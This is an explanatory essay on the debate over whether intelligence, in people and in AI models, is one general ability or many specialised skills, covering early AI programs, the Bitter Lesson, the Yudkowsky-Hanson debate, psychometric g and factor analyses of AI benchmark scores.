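In about 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS). They kept its method separate from its information about each problem so that one program could work on many subjects. The user supplied a starting state, a goal, a list of operators (actions that change one state into another) and a table showing which operators reduce which kinds of difference. As UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* explains, the program found a difference between the current state and the goal and picked an operator likely to reduce it. It repeated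 this until no difference remained.

Solving the equation 5x + 3 = 2x + 15 means reaching a line of the form "x = a number". Subtracting the unwanted 2x from both sides gives 3x + 3 = 15, subtracting the unwanted 3 gives 3x = 12, and dividing by 3 gives x = 4. Each step reduces a difference between the current line and the goal, and no step has to be undone.

The General Problem Solver could solve simple puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs, but real problems had too many possible sequences of steps for it to search. If ten operators apply at each step and the solution takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider.

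Newell and Simon still thought that AI was finding general laws. In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they compared these laws to the germ theory of disease. Germ theory is short and has exceptions, since many diseases have other causes, but it helped doctors know what to look for. Newell and Simon called such statements "laws of qualitative structure" and proposed two for AI. The first was that a physical system that stores and manipulates symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The second was that such systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating and modifying possible solutions and using clues to try the promising ones early.

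These laws are general but predict very little. Nobody could use them to work out how well a given program would play chess. The claim that symbols are necessary also looks doubtful now, because language models were not designed as symbol systems of this kind. However, researchers may yet find equivalent mechanisms inside them.

Newell and Simon, who helped create the General Problem Solver (GPS), did not believe in a single "intelligence principle" either. They called techniques like those in GPS "weak methods", for use when a program has too little knowledge about a problem to avoid searching. Strong chess players rarely consider more than a hundred branches, which Newell and Simon attributed to a memory of about 50,000 patterns. So they already expected expert performance to require a very large store of specific knowledge.

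### Feigenbaum and expert systems

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University went further in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). He argued that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and much less from the generality of its reasoning method. He quoted an observation from an earlier paper of his that human experts are weak problem-solvers outside their specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

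Feigenbaum's first example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Its medical knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules. One rule was that there was strong evidence of emphysema if a patient had at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least mild trouble absorbing gas, and two measures of lung volume well above what doctors would predict. Feigenbaum's team extracted the rules from an expert with the help of 100 cases, then tested the program on 150 others. Its diagnoses matched the expert's in roughly 90% to 100% of them, depending on the disease and on whether a near miss on severity counted as a match. The work took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering.

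Agreement with an expert does not prove that a diagnosis is correct, but GPS had no comparable use in a hospital. PUFF's design also illustrates Feigenbaum's point. The engineers reused the whole reasoning program from MYCIN, an earlier system for infectious diseases, and replaced its medical rules. The general part took almost no extra work, and most of the effort went into the 55 new rules, which were useful only for diagnosing lung disease.

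Feigenbaum also quoted the researchers Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert, who thought that AI's paradigm had changed. In their view, the fundamental problem was now how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it, rather than how to find a few powerful techniques. This is close to the many-tools view, and in 1977 the evidence for it was good.

### Cyc

Expert systems failed badly on anything their rules did not cover, and getting rules out of experts was slow, partly because experts know more than they can put into words. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called these problems brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. They wrote that machine learning was an elegant answer but had trouble scaling up because programs had no broad base of knowledge to build on.

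Douglas Lenat's solution was to type in that knowledge base by hand. His Cyc project, begun in 1984, expressed common sense as statements in formal logic, from which a program could deduce others. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued that a program needs a great deal of knowledge to do a complex task well. When something unexpected happens, they argued, it also needs to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements.

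Lenat planned for people to enter knowledge by hand only until they had primed a "knowledge pump", after which Cyc would begin to learn by reading ordinary text and doing its own experiments (Yuxi Liu, the project's historian, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc*, Tsai, 2025). Cyc never began to learn this way. Liu's *Cyc* estimates that after 40 years the project had used 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million rules, or about $7 a rule, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

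Cyc did have some uses. In 2016 a company called Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic on a version that let doctors search for patients to enrol in clinical studies, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). The program was supposed to give a chain of logical reasons for each patient it chose. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argued for combining such auditable reasoning with language models. But few outsiders adopted Cyc, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because the system was closed.

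The failure of Cyc was a defeat for entering knowledge by hand, though it is often taken as a defeat for the idea that intelligence needs masses of knowledge. Language models learned by reading, as Lenat had hoped Cyc would, and they needed no hand-made base to start from. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) fully accepts Lenat's premise that an AI must have a lot of knowledge of the world built in. The open questions were how to encode that knowledge and how to use it.

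### "The Bitter Lesson"

The "bitter lesson" that LeCun and his co-authors accept comes from Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), the best-known argument for general methods. Sutton claims that over 70 years of research, methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge by a large margin, and he gives four cases.

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.
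- In Go, the same thing happened 20 years later, with the addition of learning by self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.
- In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed. Suppose its price halves every two years. Over a three-year project, the same money buys less than three times as much, so a trick based on human knowledge may well be the better choice. Over 20 years it buys about 1,000 times as much, and the trick may not work with that much computing power. This is easy to misjudge. In 1976 Newell and Simon listed the poor prospects of brute-force chess among the important findings of their field, but a brute-force chess computer beat Kasparov 21 years later.

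The essay supports the general-theory view less than its reputation suggests. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. Hanson would agree, but Sutton thinks a short learning method can capture this complexity, and Hanson doubted that.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the main objection within days, in *A Better Lesson*. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarises his argument as being that search and learning succeeded only because people made ingenious design choices, so none of Sutton's examples is purely search and learning. Sutton's own account of vision supports this. He says that modern networks use "only" convolution and certain invariances, but convolution relies on human knowledge about pictures. It applies the same small detector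 all over an image, which works because an edge looks much the same wherever it is.

Brooks is right about this, but it doesn't justify the older approach. People now build in a few broad facts, such as that images have the same sort of structure everywhere, instead of thousands of facts about cats and chairs. Sutton's cases are also favourable, because games allow unlimited practice, and speech and pictures are plentiful. The lesson could easily fail where data are scarce.

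Sutton's argument also offers little to people who want to understand intelligence. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) observes that many researchers hope to learn about the nature of intelligence, but that Sutton seems to leave no role for insights from mathematics or psychology. If he is right, researchers will find breakthrough algorithms but perhaps no general law of what minds contain.

### AlphaGo Zero and the score of the debate

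AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had learned partly from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules. A single neural network took a position as input and estimated which moves were good and who was likely to win. The program played against itself, using these estimates to search several moves ahead. Training then shifted the network's estimates towards the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games, which improved later searches. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none.

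Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero's success was strong evidence against Hanson. On his reading, Hanson's theory was that AI cannot advance suddenly because a machine would have to duplicate the knowledge people have accumulated. In Go that knowledge included centuries of opening theory and teaching, and AlphaGo Zero played better without any of it. Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a closed game that suits self-play, and pointed out that people had the same rules and still took centuries. He said that if his opponents now wanted to argue that the wider world contains facts that even very fast learners cannot pick up quickly, they should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

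Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that one big earthquake is little reason to revise an estimate, but how little depends on how many earlier earthquakes are on record. Suppose past advances give a tail index of 2, and the next advance is 1,000 times the minimum size. The standard estimate falls only to 1.97 if there are 1,000 earlier advances on record, but to 0.92 if there are ten, which is low enough for a single advance to outweigh most of the others. Hanson was drawing on a large record from all of science and technology. Yudkowsky thought AI was different, and AI alone had far fewer comparable events. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether AI belongs in the same distribution as other fields, which AlphaGo Zero could not settle.

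Hanson also replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without human knowledge, and that AlphaGo Zero was a narrow tool. This was fair in 2017. DeepMind soon used nearly the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi, so the method was more general than any one player it produced. But it still needed a perfect simulator of the problem, which few jobs have.

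*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written after the release of GPT-4, reviewed about 700 pages of debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson from 2008 to 2013 and scored the predictions that could by then be checked. It scored them by whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
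| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more, algorithms or compute? | Algorithms, by far | Compute and content | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear |

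Overall the essay puts Hanson a little ahead of Yudkowsky. Hanson's worst miss was Cyc, which he admired for the size of its knowledge base. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English word in Cyc with a meaningless label to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as well after such a change, but he thought Cyc might only be able to count. Yudkowsky's worst miss was his guess that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's.

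*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* leans towards Hanson's view that progress comes from a great many insights rather than a handful. Yudkowsky had talked of about ten insights, or perhaps one or two important ones, while OpenAI's Sam Altman attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to hundreds of little things. Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for expecting simple designs to work across many subjects, as GPT-3 did, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds no clear statement of that prediction in the debate.

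In the comments, readers challenged the scoring. One was surprised that Hanson had won the point about sharing, arguing that language models can train on each other's output but have no good way to transfer their internal knowledge directly. A second reader agreed, because developers mostly discard old models and train new ones from scratch. Another sided with Hanson on the importance of compute, huge investment and large companies selling to the world, but gave Yudkowsky an obvious advantage on short timelines and very general architectures. The essay's list of clear results omits very general architectures, the item that bears most directly on the general-theory view.

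The essay also mistakenly counts both the programs that learned the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 as needing human games to get started. DeepMind's StarCraft program did, but OpenAI trained its Dota program by self-play from random starting values, although people helped design the rewards. Language models are stronger evidence for Hanson on the question of human knowledge, because they learn from a large share of everything people have written.

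### Contests in programming and mathematics

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published by OpenAI in 2025, comes about as close as any study has to a direct test of general against specialised design. It compares two reasoning models. The first, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 with extra training in programming and a human-designed strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. It split each problem into parts, wrote 10,000 programs for each part, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted 50 programs. The second, o3, was a later general model with no human-designed strategy for the contest. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 it had reasoned about longest.

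The researchers also rated the models on problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and gives contestants ratings similar to those in chess.

| Model | Hand-built strategy | Codeforces rating | Olympiad score, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | No | 1,673 | |
| o1-ioi | No | 1,807 | |
| o1-ioi | Yes | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | No | 2,724 | 396 |

The hand-built strategy raised o1-ioi's rating by about 400 points, three times as much as its extra training did. o3 then scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi with both, a gap that in chess would mean taking about 95% of the points in a match. o3's olympiad score was good enough for a gold medal, a level the specialised o1-ioi reached only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem.

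This is the pattern Sutton describes, but the hand-built strategy might still have helped o3. OpenAI trained o3 later and with more reinforcement learning, and did not report what it would have scored with the strategy added. o3 also learned to check its own work. On hard problems, it would write a slow, simple program that was sure to be right and use it to check the answers of its fast one. People had built a similar kind of checking into o1-ioi by hand. The general method still used a narrow tool, but found it by itself, which Hanson had thought would be difficult.

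At the International Mathematical Olympiad, general language models scored higher in 2025 than specialised systems had in 2024. In 2024 DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof for algebra and number theory and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. People first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. In 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in English and worked within the contestants' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. They each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold.

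The 2024 and 2025 olympiads had different problems, so the seven extra points mean little. The change in method matters more, because nobody had to translate the 2025 problems into a formal language. Google had still given its general model extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general tips on olympiad problems.

In 2026 models built for general use moved on from contests to open problems. The minimum-spanning-tree method of November came mainly from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's customers also use for office work and programming. In July the mathematician Terence Tao wrote about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao thought brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find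 it. Mathematicians still use specialised proof-checking programs to confirm many of the results, but general models now supply the ideas. Feigenbaum's rule that experts are weak outside their specialty no longer describes the best machines very well.

### Where specialised systems still lead

Chess shows why Sutton should not be read too simply. Leela, a program in the style of AlphaGo Zero, became the best chess player in the world by playing itself on an enormous scale. Its rival Stockfish was a conventional program built around fast search. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025) describes how the Stockfish team borrowed Leela's learning techniques but trained a network hundreds of times smaller and put it inside their existing search. Stockfish, which now runs on a phone, could then look further ahead on the same hardware, and it overtook Leela at once.

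Breunig takes this as a limit to the bitter lesson. It is at least as much an example of combining search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends, with a lot of careful engineering. But that engineering was only for chess, and the resulting system beat a bigger general learner.

The winning design for predicting protein structure also contained knowledge of the subject. Two parts of a protein that touch each other in its folded shape tend to change together as species evolve, so DeepMind built the network in AlphaFold 2 (2021) around comparisons between a protein and its relatives in other species. In AlphaFold 3 (2024), DeepMind cut back that part of the design and made the system more general by extending it to DNA and other molecules, though it still worked only on molecules.

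Weather forecasting is similar. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a network with about 37 million adjustable values, nearly 2,000 times fewer than Chinchilla. It learned from 39 years of weather records and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. It was more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 measures than the leading conventional system, which calculates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Sutton could cite this as a case of learning beating equations written by experts, though Hanson could point out that GraphCast only predicts the weather.

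These systems all use many measurements that ordinary text does not contain, and their outputs are nothing like sentences. A general model may lack these data or use them inefficiently. Both are good reasons to expect specialised systems to remain in use, though we can learn little from either about the nature of intelligence.

### Many services or one model

Eric Drexler of Oxford University based a forecast on such cases in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he expected superhuman AI to arrive as many separate services, for tasks such as translating, designing rockets and running election campaigns. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Similarly, nobody would need a single AI that both translated languages and played Go.

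The reviewer, Scott Alexander, raised a difficulty that is still relevant. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from. People manage them with common sense, which seems to come from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler agreed that AI would need broad knowledge for such work, but held that a system with it could still be a service, without goals of its own.

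Drexler's picture was half right as a forecast about products. A single language model now translates, writes software and drafts campaign speeches, and developers found it cheaper to train one broad model than a separate one for each job. But the model often uses narrower tools for part of the work. It runs a program to do long arithmetic, searches the Web for a recent fact, or sends a proof to a checker, and it can run the chess engine Stockfish to find an excellent move.

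When a general model solves a problem with tools, it is harder to judge which side the result supports. The narrow tools did part of the work, as Hanson would expect, but something had to choose a suitable tool, put the problem into the right form and notice when the answer made no sense. GPS used a table for this, which people filled in for each subject. Language models do it across thousands of subjects without such a table. It is not obvious from watching them work whether this is a single ability or another large collection of habits.

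### Skills trained one at a time

AI companies' training methods suggest that their models are collections of separate skills. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach AI models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this preparation would be pointless if the models were about to learn on the job as people do, since people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this training to expert systems. Companies paid experts to turn their thinking into rules for those systems, and they now pay billions of dollars for experts to write examples that a model can imitate.

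Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the same case more strongly, arguing that models get good at whatever they have had the chance to practise and do not draw on one general ability that accumulates. He cites the company Mechanize, which says that each of its training environments takes one engineer a week and addresses one observed failure. At that rate, Hanson's illustrative 100,000 tools would take about 2,000 engineer-years, about as much work as Cyc took. Reed thinks models have improved fastest at programming because the Internet contains the code itself, whereas for most jobs, such as negotiating or raising money, it has only descriptions and advice.

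Efficiency could explain some of this, since a company that sells millions of copies of a model saves a great deal by teaching it to use Excel once, even if each copy could have learned by itself. Dwarkesh Patel accepts this for common tools, but replies that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one firm, which no laboratory can teach in advance. One of his readers made a better objection, that practice on enough different tasks might teach a model to handle unfamiliar ones, just as predicting enough text gave it common sense. If so, training skills one by one would be the route to a general ability. Reed had seen no compelling evidence of this by May 2026.

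Experiments on transfer have had mixed results. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared language models pretrained with and without computer code. Code improved scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2% on general knowledge, while it improved programming about 12-fold. So there was some far transfer (improvement in skills unlike the one trained), which most of the brain-training studies failed to find in people, but it was much smaller than the improvement in programming.

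Training a general model further on one skill can improve or worsen its other skills. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much at other tasks. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also got better at other kinds of task, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them. The mathematics was the same for both, so how far a skill carries over depends on how the model learned it as well as on how similar the tasks are, whereas Thorndike's theory of identical elements considers only the similarity.

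In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own daily work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two of Anthropic's models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of capabilities.

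If one general ability determined performance, two models with the same index score should have done about equally well on new work. The 17-point gap suggests that something else matters, perhaps particular skills that only one company had trained. But this is one comparison of two models on one organisation's tasks, and the gap might come from patience or care in checking, which are also quite general qualities, even if benchmarks don't measure them.

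A cleaner experiment would control what the models had practised. A laboratory could train copies of one pretrained model by reinforcement learning on 10, 50 or 90 kinds of task, using the same total compute for each copy. Outsiders would then choose new kinds of task to test them on, some similar to the training tasks and some very different. If training builds separate skills, it should help with the similar tasks but barely help with the different ones, however many kinds of task a copy had practised. If it builds one general ability, practising more kinds of task should also improve performance on the different ones.

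The most informative measure would be how quickly each copy learns something new, since even a very intelligent newcomer starts out ignorant. Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner attended by a biologist whose work included examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher there said that one could easily train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a human assistant would pick up the local method after a few corrections. A general ability should let a model trained on browsers, spreadsheets and proofs do the same, whereas a model with only a collection of skills would need a new set of labelled slides for every laboratory.

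## One general ability or many, in people and in AI models

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people who do well at many tasks have one general ability or many separate ones. The argument began in 1904, when Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even in subjects as different as classics and music. He could have found the opposite, since time spent studying one subject can't be spent on another. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between pairs of mental tests in people at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly.

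### Spearman's general factor

Spearman proposed that every test measures a single general ability, which he called g, together with something peculiar to that test. The correlation between a test and g is the test's loading. If two tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{12} = a_1 a_2$$

In Spearman's data from a small preparatory school, classics correlated 0.78 with English and 0.70 with mathematics, and English correlated 0.64 with mathematics. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.85, the square of the loading for classics, so that loading is 0.92. The loadings for English and mathematics are then 0.84 and 0.76. Music correlated 0.63 with classics, so its loading is 0.68. The theory then predicts that music will correlate 0.58 with English and 0.52 with mathematics. Spearman found 0.51 for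 both, which is quite close, though he had tested only a few dozen boys.

Researchers now often use principal component analysis, in which a computer looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.47, the share is 51%, compared with 8% if the tests were unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the typical range for people. Factor analysis, a related method, usually gives a somewhat lower figure because it excludes variation specific to a single test.

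Krakauer distinguishes this statistical g, which summarises a table of scores, from a psychological g, a real capacity that causes the scores to correlate. A psychological g would support the general-theory view much more strongly, but the statistics don't establish that it exists.

### Thomson's model

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent elements, and being strong in one says nothing about being strong in another. Each test draws on some of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those elements. If one test uses 60% of the elements and another uses 50%, they will share about 300 (0.6 × 0.5 × 1,000). The expected correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the geometric mean of the two totals:

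$$r = \frac{300}{\sqrt{600 \times 500}} = \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.55$$

The result also equals √0.6 times √0.5. Applying Spearman's method to such tests would therefore give loadings of 0.77 and 0.71 and a nearly perfect fit, although nothing in the model corresponds to g.

Hanson has made the same point about the brain. Most mental tasks use many modules, so a common factor would appear even if the modules varied independently. He is right that the factor doesn't refute his view, but the size of the correlations between tests limits how narrow the modules can be. If the mind had 100,000 tools and each test used a random 1,000 of them, two tests would share about ten tools and correlate at only 0.01. To reach 0.47, each test would have to use nearly half of the tools, so a typical tool would help with nearly half of all mental tasks, too many for it to count as narrow.

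Hanson could reply that tests don't draw tools at random. Nearly all tests require people to follow instructions, concentrate and hold several things in mind. If each test used 1,000 tools and 470 were the same in every test, the correlation between tests would be 0.47. In that case g would be real, but it would measure a few hundred widely used tools. This is a compromise between the two views, since intelligence would have many parts, some of which matter for almost everything.

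### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism. A child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reasoning problems easier to follow. Abilities that start out unrelated can become correlated because each helps the others to grow. In a simplified version of their model, growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + c\sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

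Here x is the final level of an ability, K is the level it would reach alone, and c is how much each of the other abilities raises it. If there are ten abilities with independent K values and c is only 0.073, their final levels correlate at about 0.47, as in people.

If mutualism is right, training one ability should improve the others, but only slightly. In the same ten-ability model, a course that permanently raised one ability by 0.8 standard deviations would eventually raise the others by about 0.14, and by less at first. Most brain-training studies found almost no transfer to distant skills, but studies of short courses could easily miss an effect that small, so their results are weak evidence against mutualism.

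### Genes and other ways to choose between the explanations

Genetic research shows that inherited differences in intelligence come from many genes with small effects rather than a few with large ones. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared DNA with test scores in about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome linked to the scores. Their genetic predictor accounted for only about 5% of the differences in scores. Estimates of the total genetic influence are several times higher, so most of it must come from thousands of variants whose effects are too small to detect individually.

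This looks like Hanson's picture of many small contributions, but thousands of variants could also act through one property of the brain, such as how reliably its cells pass on signals. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues studied the genetics of seven mental tests and found that a shared factor accounted for a little under 60% of the genetic variation in them, with the rest specific to particular tests. Even the shared factor may not have a single cause. In Thomson's model, a variant that improves one element affects every test that uses it, and under mutualism a variant that helps one ability indirectly helps the others.

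Evidence about how abilities change can do more to separate the explanations. If g is a single cause, whatever raises it should raise each test score in proportion to that test's loading on g. An extra year of schooling does not seem to raise scores in that pattern. Thomson's model implies that scores on two tests with no elements in common would not correlate. Mutualism implies that a child who is ahead in one ability should later improve faster in another. Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported this pattern in 2017 for vocabulary and reasoning in 785 people aged 14 to 25, but the study was observational, so something else could have driven both. The three explanations can also be true together.

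### General factors in AI models

The same methods work on AI models if one treats each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores. The second mainly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%.

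Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

The stronger general factor in AI models doesn't mean that they have more general minds than people. The tests had a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired, so luck had little effect on the scores. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger factor. The number of factors also depends on the models and tests used. *ADELE technical blog* points out that a 2023 study found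 three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places benchmarks as well as models on its scale. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

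- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

The formula lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 2. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The formula puts its capability one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder, and model B is two units more capable than model A.

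Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks all at once. If every model had taken every test, there would be about five times as many scores. The current version combines 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index assumes a single dimension of capability, so it can't be evidence that there is only one. Its predictions can still be tested against the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, one number per model accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But some of the errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

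Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked directly for a second dimension. The first component captured about half the variance, and the second was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on the second if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at video and very hard mathematics. The author showed this list of traits to a colleague, who recognised it as a description of Claude. The finding is modest, but it suggests that one company's choices can show up as a dimension of ability.

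### What the factor may be measuring

A common factor in AI models' scores could reflect how much computing power and data went into each model. Suppose a model's score on each of two unrelated skills is the sum of an effect of training size and an independent effect specific to that skill, and the two effects vary equally across models. The scores will correlate at 0.5. If the models' sizes are spread twice as widely, the variance due to size quadruples and the correlation rises to 0.8, although the skills haven't changed.

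Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, but warned that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above GPT-2 from 2019. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models built in the same way, the first principal component of benchmark scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

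Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks, from counting objects to recognising sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for each model's number of parameters. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains. Some of the remainder could come from the amount or quality of training text, which the number of parameters doesn't measure.

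Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor a proxy for scale. In an ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In an analysis that included size, it split into two factors, with 41% and 36%. But Kearns had also adjusted the scores to allow for guessing and for tests that were too easy or too hard. That adjustment alone gave almost the same split, at 41% and 37%, so the split doesn't show that size created the general factor.

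Krakauer also analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. It still accounted for 77% after he removed the steady improvement over time. So even among models released at about the same time, those that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others.

Even if training compute explained the whole factor, we still wouldn't know what compute produces. A larger training run could strengthen one general mechanism, or it could add thousands of separate pieces of knowledge that help on different tests. The second possibility is close to Thomson's model, and the quantization model of scaling laws describes how it might happen.

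The companies that build the models could also produce a general factor by improving many abilities separately. The article on "Claudiness" contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability governs all the scores, with a "contingent" one, in which developers must work on each ability separately but do so because customers want them all. A rich company that hires experts in law, medicine and programming will produce a model good at all three, so benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

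People also choose which tests and models to include. Developers know the popular benchmarks and train with them in mind. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being excellent in its own field. The studies compare language models almost exclusively. The general factor would be much weaker if they added the chess program Stockfish, the protein program AlphaFold and the weather program GraphCast, because each is outstanding at one task and unable to attempt the rest.

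### Signs of splitting in 2026

If companies are now training their models for particular kinds of work, the general factor should be getting weaker. Krakauer reports that it is. He divided models into four periods and analysed their scores on the same four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
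|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

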